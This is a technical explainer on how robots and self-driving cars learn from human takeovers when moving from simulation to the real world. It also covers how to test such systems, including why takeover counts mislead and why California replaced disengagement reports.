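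*Active Generative Simulation* (2026) instead adjusts what the simulator produces to improve performance on the real task. For a car whose sensors can register ambulances, the simulator would generate more encounters with ambulances and similar-looking vans.

An average success rate can hide harm in one condition. With unmatched simulated data, the conveyor-belt policy trained from scratch improved from 52% to 58% overall, but under red light it fell from two successes in eight trials to none. Eight trials are too few to prove harm, but the drop is a good reason to run more. A score that stays low at every ratio of simulated to real data points to a different problem. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), five times as much simulated as real data worked better than an equal mix for one kind of policy, while another kind scored zero on two tasks at every ratio.

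When engineers know of a conflict, they can train the policy at several ratios of simulated and human data and compare its actions in held-out recordings of encounters with ambulances and vans. If the car pulls over more often beside both as w rises, the policy is still combining contradictory examples and needs better input. If the car pulls over beside ambulances and continues beside vans at every reasonable ratio, the policy has learned to tell them apart.

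## Learning from corrections without overwriting the simulated policy

Co-training adjusts the whole policy, so a few dozen drives past ambulances can also change how the car takes an ordinary bend. Engineers who trust most of what the car learned in simulation may prefer to freeze that policy and train a small correction layer on top of it. Others let the policy change, but treat a takeover as evidence that something went wrong, without training the car to copy what the driver did. The two groups disagree about how well people correct the car.

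### A layer on top of a frozen policy

Yunfan Jiang, Chen Wang and colleagues proposed a correction layer for simulated policies in *TRANSIC* (2024). A person watches the policy run on a real robot and takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. A second model then learns the difference between the person's action and the one the policy proposed. Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026), in *ReDex*, describe the result as a residual with a learned on-off gate. The layer receives the robot's observations and the simulated policy's proposed action, and it outputs an adjustment. The robot carries out

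a = π(o) + g(o) · Δ(o, π(o))

where Δ is the adjustment and g(o) is the gate, which is 1 where the layer expects a person to take over and 0 everywhere else. If the policy proposes 100 km/h and the driver slowed to 20 km/h, the layer learns an adjustment of −80 km/h. With the gate at 0, the car does exactly what it learned in simulation.

The gate protects the simulated policy, but it can only distinguish situations that differ in its input. In the ten drives past large white vehicles, the person took over once. If the gate's input is the same in all ten, it estimates a 10% chance of a takeover. With a 50% cut-off, it therefore stays closed beside every ambulance, but lowering the cut-off to 5% opens it beside every white van, so the car pulls over for all of them. Freezing the policy thus limits the conflict to white vehicles but does not resolve it.

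One advantage of a correction layer is that it can use inputs the simulated policy doesn't receive. Engineers can add a microphone and feed the sound only to the layer, which can then learn to open the gate when a siren sounds. They don't have to simulate sirens or retrain the original policy.

### Adjusting what the robot perceives

A layer can also change the policy's input. In *GeCo-SRT*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) built such a layer for a robot arm that perceives its surroundings as a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by depth cameras. For each of four tasks, they trained a policy on 2,000 simulated demonstrations from a motion planner. They then ran it on the real arm, where an operator took over whenever failure seemed likely, and collected 60 correction trajectories.

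The frozen policy has an encoder that turns the point cloud into features and a second part that turns those features into movements. The correction layer reads the same point cloud and produces additional features, which the program joins to the encoder's output. The layer divides the cloud into small neighbourhoods and measures how flat, how line-like and how distinctive each one is. Several small networks, called experts, process each neighbourhood, and another network sets each expert's weight. The reasoning is that a flat surface or an edge has much the same shape in a simulator as on a real table, even if its colour and texture differ.

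Training adjusts only this layer so that the whole system reproduces the recorded actions. The training set mixes corrections with simulated trajectories, as in co-training, but corrections make up 95% of it. The team ran 30 trials per task.

| Method | Pick up a cube | Stack cubes | Pick up a banana | Insert a plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated policy alone | 5.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Layer that adjusts actions | 16.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
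| TRANSIC, rebuilt for point clouds | 66.7% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Layer that adjusts perception | 80.0% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% |

The new layer averaged 50.0%, compared with 38.3% for the rebuilt TRANSIC. On the plug task, they differed by a single trial. The much larger gap between adjusting actions and adjusting perception suggests that these policies failed mainly because real point clouds differed from simulated ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may help less when the simulator's physics is inaccurate.

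The four tasks share one correction layer, which learns them in sequence. This is where some overwriting returns. Each policy stays frozen, but training the layer on a new task can spoil what it learned for an old one. To limit this, the program replays old examples and favours those that rely on experts the new task seldom uses. The chance of replaying example i is roughly proportional to

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / uⱼ

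where wᵢⱼ is the weight that example i gave to expert j and uⱼ is the new task's average use of that expert.

Learning in sequence raised average success to 63.3%, compared with 40.0% for TRANSIC with a standard replay method. Success rose from 40% to 60% on banana picking and from 36.7% to 53.3% on plug insertion. Some of the overall gain is probably chance, since success on cube picking also rose, from 80.0% to 86.7%, even though it was learned first and couldn't benefit from earlier tasks.

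The success rates were measured right after the layer learned each task. Stacking began at 53.3% but lost an average of 72% of that success as the layer learned other tasks, which leaves about 15%. The reported average loss of 26.5% includes a zero for the final task, because no training followed it. Across the other three tasks, the average loss is about 35%. Saving a copy of the layer after each task would avoid the loss, if the robot knows which task it is doing.

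Earlier tasks helped most when they resembled the new one. With only ten corrections for stacking, the robot succeeded 40.0% of the time if the layer had already learned to pick up cubes, 26.7% if the layer started from scratch, and 16.7% if it had learned to insert plugs.

### Guiding one finger at a time

Remote control works poorly for a robot hand because the operator has to coordinate five fingers without feeling what they touch. Li and colleagues let the operator correct only the fingers that go wrong. They trained one policy in simulation to flip an object and another to turn a screwdriver. Both policies receive the positions of the hand's 12 joints as input, but no touch data.

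While the policy runs on the real hand, the operator presses a key to select a finger. That finger becomes soft enough to push by hand, while the frozen policy keeps moving the others. The policy also receives the corrected finger's real position, so it can adapt to the change. In the flipping task, the operator usually corrected the policy by pulling the thumb back slightly so that the object could turn.

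Recording the finger's position is not enough, because two fingers in the same place can press with very different force. The hand's motors push harder the further a joint is from its target. If the program stored only the position where the finger touched the screwdriver, the robot would later reach that point and hardly press at all. Li and colleagues therefore set the training target to

q + K⁻¹Jᵀf

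where q is the measured joint positions, f is the force at the fingertip, J converts that force into joint torques and K is a chosen stiffness. The target lies slightly beyond the surface, so the finger presses against it.

*ReDex* then trains a new policy to copy entire corrected runs, including the actions that the simulated policy chose for the other fingers, whereas TRANSIC keeps a correction layer. The new policy also receives the fingertip forces. The team trained a separate policy for each object, using 30 successful runs for each flipped object and 10 for each screwdriver.

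| Task | Simulated policy | TRANSIC-style layer | ReDex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a block | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Flip a phone | 3 of 25 | Not tested | 23 of 25 |
| Turn a normal screwdriver | 26% of a full turn | 42% | 95% |
| Turn a small screwdriver | 33% | Not tested | 99% |
| Turn a large screwdriver | 19% | Not tested | 92% |

For the block, the operator guided the thumb for a total of 2.4 minutes, compared with 13.2 minutes spent guiding the hand through 30 complete demonstrations. Neither time includes failed attempts or resets. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison for the screwdrivers because complete demonstrations were hard to give and even successful ones could replay unreliably. With ReDex, the operator guided at least one finger for 39% to 84% of the recorded screwdriver time.

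The TRANSIC-style layer learned from the same corrected runs, but its gate seldom opened. A layer that adjusted every action did no better, flipping the block once in 25 attempts, because it sometimes disturbed movements that were already right. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the small amount of correction data. They present the two layers as reference points rather than a controlled comparison, since each predicted one step at a time while the ReDex policy predicted 16. Correction layers can work in other settings, as TRANSIC did much better in tests by Yu and colleagues, but this result shows that a gate can open too rarely when corrections are brief and infrequent, as they would be with ambulances.

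A new policy that copies whole runs learns only from situations in the recordings, so it may lose some of the simulated policy's ability to handle others. Li and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. However, engineers can still return to the original policy when they need to adapt the hand to a new object.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

All of these methods copy what the person did, which is a mistake if the person reacted badly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position.

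RLIF learns only from the fact that a person took over, not from what they did next. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, which means the fewest takeovers. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions. If γ is 0.9, an action that leads to the penalised step five steps later has a value of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59, so training also discourages the actions that lead up to a takeover. Expert Intervention Learning has a similar aim, but marks a fixed window of actions as bad.

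The method assumes that people step in more often when the policy is doing badly. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with supervisors of varying skill. A program decided when to take over by comparing the value of the policy's action with the value of the supervisor's action, so a supervisor could recognise a bad action without being able to do the task well. The scores for turning a pen with a simulated hand are percentages of a strong reference policy's score.

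| Supervisor's own skill | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |

HG-DAgger copies the supervisor, so its score fell sharply as the supervisor got worse. RLIF far outperformed a supervisor who could barely do the task, but only when the supervisor took over at informative moments. With a human supervising a real robot, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after six rounds (about 20 minutes) and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

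What the car learns depends on what else the supervisor objects to. "Keep driving" beside a large white vehicle leads to a takeover one time in ten, so its average reward is −0.1. If the supervisor never objects when the car pulls over, the average reward for pulling over is 0, and the car will do it beside every white van. If the supervisor takes over whenever the car pulls over unnecessarily, that average falls to −0.9, and the car keeps driving past ambulances. Reinforcement learning cannot do better than these outcomes while the car can't tell ambulances from white vans.

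### Why avoiding takeovers is not enough

A policy can avoid every takeover and still fail at its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) demonstrate this with a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor that stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. Landers trained with RLIF's objective avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground, so they never landed.

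The paper explains this geometrically. Let φ(s, a) be the chance that the supervisor steps in when the policy takes action a in situation s. Each policy has a visitation distribution d, which gives the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of situation and action. Its rate of takeovers is the average

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a).

The possible distributions form a polytope, a many-sided solid in a space with one dimension for each combination. I is linear in d, so the distributions that minimize it form a face of that solid. In two dimensions, this is like lowering a ruler onto a polygon until it touches a corner or an edge. The face is one point if the supervisor steps in at every departure from a single best policy, and avoiding takeovers is then enough to find that policy. But if the supervisor objects to just one bad action, the face is large and contains many useless policies.

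Something else has to choose among the policies on that face. Pronovost and colleagues use the policy the system had before. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · D(π(sₜ), π₀(sₜ))]

where π₀ is the earlier policy, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, and ω sets the strength of the pull towards the old policy. The paper proves that the best solution to this kind of objective never has a higher rate of takeovers than π₀. RLIF has no such guarantee, because its training rewards varied actions instead of staying close to a policy that already works.

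With a supervisor that reacted immediately, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When the supervisor took over 32 steps late, RIFT's success rate stayed at 99% and RLIF's fell to 1%. False alarms hurt RIFT more than the delay did. When they were so frequent that 99% of successful landings would have included at least one, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's. The supervisors were all programs, and the earlier policies were trained to imitate an expert program's demonstrations in the same simulator.

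Within the theory, this comes closest to keeping a simulated policy while fixing its mistakes, but ω has to suit the mistake. Suppose the old policy pulls over beside a white vehicle 1% of the time, "keep driving" leads to a takeover 10% of the time, and the supervisor never objects to pulling over. For a single decision, the best new policy multiplies each old probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales. With ω at 0.1, the car pulls over 2.7% of the time. With ω at 0.001, it pulls over almost every time. A large ω preserves the old behaviour beside ambulances as well as vans. If ω is small, a few takeovers change the behaviour beside both.

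The earlier policy must also contain useful information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues built a policy that had learned only from takeovers and succeeded nearly half the time. RIFT barely changed that success rate, since the policy held no information beyond what the takeovers provided. A policy trained on a realistic driving simulator would meet this requirement, because it has learned where the car should go.

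### Modelling why the person did or did not step in

RLIF gives the same reward of 0 to an excellent action and to one that the person merely tolerated. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model the person's decision to step in, aiming to get more information from the moments without a takeover. In their example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to take over if the jar is glass and less likely if it is plastic. The decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how bad the result would be.

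A person also has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. The model therefore includes π̂, the person's own prediction of what the robot will do. If the person would take action a in situation s, the probability that they step in is

Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where Q is the value of an action, the average runs over the actions a′ that π̂ predicts, c is the effort of taking over and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that the person's action is worth 2 more than the expected robot action and that c is 1. The formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. If the difference is only 0.5, it gives Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If taking over is so awkward that c is 3, a difference of 2 leads to a takeover only 16% of the time, so the absence of one is weak evidence of approval.

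MILE isn't given Q or π̂, so it trains one network as the robot's policy and another as the person's prediction of what the robot will do. Half of the training loss trains both networks to predict when takeovers happen, and the other half trains the policy to copy the person's actions during takeovers. MILE therefore learns from the decision to step in, as RLIF does, but it also assumes that the person's actions are close to expert.

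MILE reached 80% success at putting an octagonal block through a matching hole with a real robot arm, after four rounds of three corrected attempts each. Methods that used only imitation made little progress. In a study with ten people, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. The simulated comparisons are less convincing because the simulated supervisor followed the same model of takeovers that MILE assumes.

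Korkmaz and Bıyık note that the model uses only the present situation, so it does not account for a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover. The *Q-OIL* pilot found that people respond to stalled progress, which suggests that this omission matters. The model also assumes that the person predicts the robot accurately. A driver who expects the car to recognise an ambulance will not take the wheel, and MILE will count this as approval of whatever the car does next.

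### Two value estimates in Q-OIL

In the same pilot, people's corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a correction is a useful hint about where to explore, but should not settle what the robot does. Their training method, *Q-OIL*, gives a small bonus to each action the person takes during a takeover. The robot also receives an ordinary reward for completing the task, so it can learn whether the person's action was good.

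A bonus of this kind can backfire. For example, suppose the car reaches its destination in two steps if it turns right. If it turns left, the person takes over and needs two more steps to get it there. Arriving earns a reward of 1, each of the person's actions earns a bonus of 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

With a single value estimate, the person's last action is worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the one before it is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.09. Turning left leads to that earlier action, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.09 = 0.98, while turning right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The car learns to turn left because the mistake leads to a takeover, which brings bonuses.

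*Q-OIL* keeps two estimates. The task estimate leaves out the bonus:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

The optimistic estimate includes the bonus for the present action, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task estimate:

Q_opt(s, a) = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

Here r is the task reward, b is the bonus (zero unless the person is in control), and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The policy uses the optimistic estimate to choose actions.

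| Action | Single estimate | Task estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Turn left, the mistake | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Person's first action | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Person's second action | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The policy still favors the person's actions but no longer favors turning left, because the bonus stops at the takeover and is not passed back to the mistake that caused it.

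The car also eventually stops following a bad correction. Suppose the person takes four steps to reach the destination when two would do. The first of those steps has a task value of 0.9³ = 0.73 and an optimistic value of 0.83. Once the car has tried the shorter route, it chooses that route because its value is higher, at 0.9. As takeovers become rarer, examples with a bonus also make up a smaller share of the training data, so the task reward has increasing influence.

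Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrated the problem in a 20-by-20 grid where a program had to reach a goal. With one estimate, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited and the program got stuck, while with two estimates the values rose steadily towards the goal. On simulated robot tasks, *Q-OIL* worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single-estimate version got worse as the bonus grew. The method also keeps a small imitation term, which made learning faster on the longer of two tasks that real people supervised.

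In that test, four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. *Q-OIL* had the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers, while RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On three tasks with a real arm (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), *Q-OIL* achieved 10–50% higher success than the alternatives with almost 30% less human effort. Only one person supervised the real-arm tasks.

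The team also applied *Q-OIL* to a pre-trained vision-language-action model that controls two arms. They froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a correction layer. Like TRANSIC's, this layer adds a small adjustment to the model's proposed movement, but it learns the adjustment from rewards as well as from the person. The two approaches in this section can therefore work together. The comparison method was the same but had no bonus.

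| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Human control with Q-OIL | Human control without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee figures come from only ten attempts per method and the backpack figures from 30.

*Q-OIL* depends on a task reward that accounts for the mistake being corrected. If the car's reward measures only how soon it arrives, pulling over for an ambulance counts as a delay, and the bonus for copying the person has to outweigh that delay. If the bonus is too small, training could discard a correct takeover as if it were clumsy driving. RLIF avoids this problem because it penalizes the policy for the takeover itself.

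### Replacing the person with automatic helpers

Reinforcement learning on a real robot can keep a supervisor busy for long periods. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), two automatic helpers do most of that work. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration. The other is a program that estimates where the objects are and carries out a prepared plan, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again. A scheduler chooses between these helpers and the learning policy, and a person takes over only for safety.

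The scheduler learns from the task reward minus penalties for calling a helper and for leaving it in control for long periods. Because the scheduler might still rely on a good helper indefinitely and never detect that the policy has improved, it reserves periods when the policy must act alone. It lengthens these periods when the policy makes enough progress along the demonstrated path. Experience from the helpers and the person goes into the policy's replay buffer, where reinforcement learning uses it without a separate imitation objective.

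On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time on average, compared with 83.67% for the best earlier methods. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, while in HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person makes all the corrections, they controlled it for 54.03%. The helpers made many of the corrections instead, so the robot was assisted by a person or a helper for 56% of the steps. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

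The gain depends heavily on the prepared plans. Without them, and with nobody correcting the robot, success fell to zero on both tasks tested this way. A prepared plan can only handle problems its programmers thought of, and in the car's case nobody had thought of ambulances. Such plans can reduce the work of teaching a known task, but a person still has to find the blind spots.

### Copy the correction or discount it?

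The methods make different assumptions about the person, and they also start from different policies.

| Method | Use of a takeover | Assumption about the person | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSIC | Copies it in a gated layer | Corrects well | Simulated policy |
| GeCo-SRT | Copies it by adjusting perception | Corrects well | Simulated policy |
| ReDex | Copies successful corrected runs | Can repair a local error | Simulated policy |
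| RLIF | Penalises the step before it | Steps in at the right moments | A small set of earlier examples |
| RIFT | Penalises it and stays near the old policy | Objects to bad behaviour, perhaps late | Copied demonstrations |
| MILE | Copies it and models its timing | Near-expert who can predict the robot | 120 human demonstrations for the real robot |
| Q-OIL | Gives it a small bonus | Points in a useful direction, often clumsily | 10–20 demonstrations for the real arm, or a pre-trained model |
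| UniIntervene++ | Adds it to the training memory | Provides useful experience | Demonstrations on the real robot |

TRANSIC, GeCo-SRT and ReDex copy corrections as if they were right. RLIF and *Q-OIL* discount them, and the evidence for discounting is strongest when the supervisor is weak. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the supervisor's skill on three simulated tasks. With a perfect supervisor, most methods reached high success rates and HG-DAgger was competitive. *Q-OIL*'s advantage over the other methods grew as the supervisor got worse.

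People's skill in turn depends on how they give the correction. Participants in the *Q-OIL* pilot steered a simulated gripper with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views. The ReDex operator pushed the physical finger, and the team kept only successful runs. Unsurprisingly, the ReDex corrections were better to copy. Before choosing a method, engineers can have a few supervisors take over after typical errors and count how often the task then succeeds.

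Copying corrections suits errors that a person can repair reliably, especially when there are only minutes of data and no automatic way to measure success. Reinforcement learning is a better fit when people notice trouble more easily than they fix it, a sensor can detect success, and the robot can safely make thousands of attempts. If takeovers are the only signal, RIFT is safer than RLIF, as long as the earlier policy is reasonably good.

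Only the three copying methods transferred a policy from a simulator to a real robot. The RIFT experiments ran only in simulation, and the real-robot tests of RLIF, MILE, *Q-OIL* and UniIntervene++ started from human demonstrations or pre-trained models. Their results show that reinforcement learning can make good use of poor corrections, but not how much of a simulated policy it would preserve.

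For the ambulance, copying drivers is the better choice, because most of them know how to pull over and a car can't practise thousands of encounters with real ambulances to learn which response earns the most reward. A gated layer that takes input from a siren microphone would need only a modest number of staged encounters, including some with ordinary vans so that the gate also learns when to stay closed.

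## Testing whether the conflict has been resolved

Suppose engineers have added a siren microphone and retrained the car. A tester now has to judge whether it can tell ambulances from vans or has swapped one mistake for another. The tester should look at what the car does, since a better blind-spot classifier can still lead to worse driving. One average score is not enough, so the test needs three sets of situations. The tester should write down the right action for each situation before the car drives.

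| Test set | Examples | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that look alike but need different actions | An ambulance, then a white van, in the same lane at the same speed | The car does the same thing beside both |
| Ordinary situations the old policy handled | Bends, lane changes, traffic jams | The new policy fails where the old one succeeded |
| Situations nobody demonstrated | A fire engine, an ambulance crossing a junction, a siren two streets away | The car ignores the fire engine, or stops for the distant siren |

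The tester should count a pair as correct only if both actions are right. A car that pulls over beside every white vehicle gets half of the encounters right but none of the pairs. A car that cannot tell the vehicles apart pulls over beside each with the same probability q, so it gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. In 20 pairs, it would get ten or more right at most about 1.4% of the time. Ten correct pairs are good evidence that the car distinguishes the vehicles to some extent, although a car fit for the road should get nearly all of them right. Using several ambulances and vans, in varied places and light, helps to show that the car is responding to the vehicle rather than the scenery.

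If the engineers chose to have the car ask for help, the car passes when it asks beside the ambulance. Any questions it asks beside vans then count as extra work for the person, not as failures.

For ordinary situations, the tester should run both policies from the same starting points and look for cases where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 480 of 500 situations. The new one succeeds in ten of the 20 where the old one failed, but fails in ten that the old one handled. Both score 96%, but retraining may have overwritten something useful. Repeating the ten situations where only the new policy failed will show whether those failures were due to chance.

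The undemonstrated situations need their own score because a policy can improve on demonstrated tasks but barely improve on others. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained two robot models on simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks. On the real versions of those tasks, the new models succeeded 45% and 46% of the time, compared with 28% for an existing model. On seven tasks without demonstrations, they succeeded 29% and 26% of the time, compared with 26% for the existing model.

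### Why fewer takeovers can mislead

Supervised driving also produces a takeover rate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines an intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, averaged over all runs, and recommends tracking it alongside the success rate. The number of takeovers depends on the person as well as the policy:

takeovers = errors × share of errors the person catches + false alarms.

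If the car makes 100 errors a month and the supervisor catches 90 of them, there are 90 takeovers, leaving aside false alarms. If the supervisor pays less attention the next month and catches only 45, takeovers halve even though the car has not improved.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider et al., 2026) reports a study in which 22 people supervised a simulated car on five city drives. The car drove reliably until the last drive, when it failed to slow for a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier, without warning. Nineteen people stepped in only after passing the sign, and two of the 22 crashed, even though the car monitored their gaze with a modern system. Participants trusted the car more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. Each person faced the failure only once, so the study cannot show that they would have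 reacted better on the first drive.

The car regularly asked a second group of people to take over. They trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such requests help keep drivers attentive. A policy that needs less help may therefore have a less attentive supervisor. Supervisors can also take over late, which further weakens the link between takeovers and errors.

A falling count can even accompany worse behaviour. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, 2024) reports on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The rate of escalated attention warnings fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks. But the drivers had learned to respond to the first reminder before it escalated, and around these alerts they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than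 before.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which people watched road clips lasting a third of a second. People missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. The effect was smaller when people got no feedback on their answers, and they were pressing a key rather than supervising a car. Still, as a policy improves, its supervisor may miss a larger share of the remaining errors, in which case the takeover rate would exaggerate the improvement.

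Testers can measure what share of errors the supervisor catches by planting some. Airport security similarly adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. In a driving simulator, testers could make the car drift towards the edge of its lane at chosen moments. If the supervisor catches 60% of the planted errors and correctly takes over for 30 real ones, the car probably made about 50 real errors.

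Planted errors also change what people notice. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 searches with a known target into 250 ordinary ones. People found more of the targets in the ordinary searches, but later experiments showed that this benefit depended on how closely those targets resembled the planted ones. The estimate of 50 errors is therefore valid only for errors like the planted ones, and the supervisor may be less alert in sessions without planted errors.

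Takeovers are also only part of the human effort. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that the number of takeovers can fall while people spend more time on demonstrations, labels and audits.

### Why California stopped counting disengagements

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report "disengagements", when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also leave out simulation and commercial service.

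The state adopted different measures in April 2026, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and collisions (DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had argued for the change.

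A takeover now counts as a system failure only if a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. This definition excludes many harmless takeovers, but it could also exclude the takeover beside the ambulance. The software is running normally as the car passes the ambulance, so a company might classify that takeover as a precaution. Testers should therefore replay unexplained takeovers before discarding any of them.

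### Three simulated supervisors

Replacing the supervisor with a program solves the attention problem but creates others. Most simulated humans never tire or grow to trust the policy, and they often have access to the value of every action. If the same program also grades the result, the test will not reveal its mistakes. For example, the very lenient judge described earlier would miss the blind spot in both training and testing.

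As mentioned earlier, a simulated human that reacts to stalled progress ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared this rule with two others. Under one, a poor current action triggers a takeover. Under the other, takeovers happen at random, as often as they did with real people. Once in control, the simulated human followed a policy that succeeded about 50–70% of the time, to imitate people's imperfect corrections. The ranking from real people came from 48 runs. The researchers measured how well each rule reproduced it, using Spearman's rank correlation:

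ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. The stalled-progress rule had a correlation of 1.0, the highest possible. The poor-action rule favoured HG-DAgger, while random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better, so a developer who relied on either could have drawn the wrong conclusion about these methods.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a random ranking would match perfectly only 0.14% of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation of 1.0, but the result is less precise than it looks. Swapping two neighbouring methods would lower the correlation to 0.94. With real people, HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available, so there was little difference between them. Three of the six methods are close variants of one another, and each method had only eight runs with real people.

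A matching order also gives no information about success rates, as Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the rule captures everything people respond to, either. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, participants also mentioned walls, narrow passages and dead ends as reasons to step in. A simulated human is useful for deciding which methods to try with people first. If the ranking changes under another plausible rule, the methods have to be compared with real supervisors.

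### What a simulator's score can predict

Simulated tests require few resources, and several groups have compared their results with those from real robots. Ranawaka and colleagues built a system that reconstructs a scene from a video, then compared simulated and real results for five types of policy across seven tasks. The average Pearson correlation was 0.911, where 1 means simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Scoring each step of a task separately raised the correlation from 0.90 to 0.95.

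They also reported a mean maximum rank violation of 0.018. This measure is zero if the simulator never ranks two policies in the wrong order, and ranking errors count for more when the policies' real performance differs more. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends using such a measure alongside Pearson correlation, because the correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

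Simulation predicts policy rankings more reliably than success rates. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation correctly identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. *DREAM* (2026) reports that simulation ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with simulated success rates mostly 7 to 14 points too low.

Simulation can also overstate the real-world performance of policies trained in it. On the 13 tasks with simulated demonstrations, the two new *SimFoundry* models scored 51% and 61% in simulation but 45% and 46% in the real world, so one model's ten-point advantage nearly disappeared.

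All of these correlations can be high even when the simulator omits a situation that every policy handles badly. Suppose five policies complete 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of simulated drives, and the simulator is perfect except that it contains no ambulances. In the real world, one drive in 1,000 includes an ambulance, and all five policies fail those drives because they don't pull over. Each real success rate is then 0.999 times the simulated one, so the Pearson correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is correct.

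A simple check is to run the original policy in the test simulator first. It is known to drive past ambulances, so it should fail there too. If it passes, the simulator lacks the hazard or grades the action wrongly, and a pass by the new policy is not evidence that the conflict has been resolved. Building test scenes from real recordings makes it less likely that the test simulator lacks the same hazard as the training simulator, provided that someone recorded the hazard. *SimFoundry* itself currently handles only tabletop layouts, not driving scenes.

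Running more simulations does not help when simulated outcomes predict real ones poorly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. When the match was poor, the extra simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than real tests alone.

### How many drives are enough?

If an ambulance appears in one drive in 1,000, the probability that 1,000 independent drives include none is

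0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such tests would therefore provide no evidence about ambulances. A test would need about 3,000 drives to have a 95% chance of including at least one ambulance, and a single encounter would be weak evidence of how reliably the car responds.

California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles at each phase before commercial service. At ten miles per drive, that is 5,000 drives, with about five ambulance encounters. Even if the car handled all five correctly, its true failure rate beside ambulances could be as high as 45%, since a car with that failure rate would still handle five in a row correctly about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

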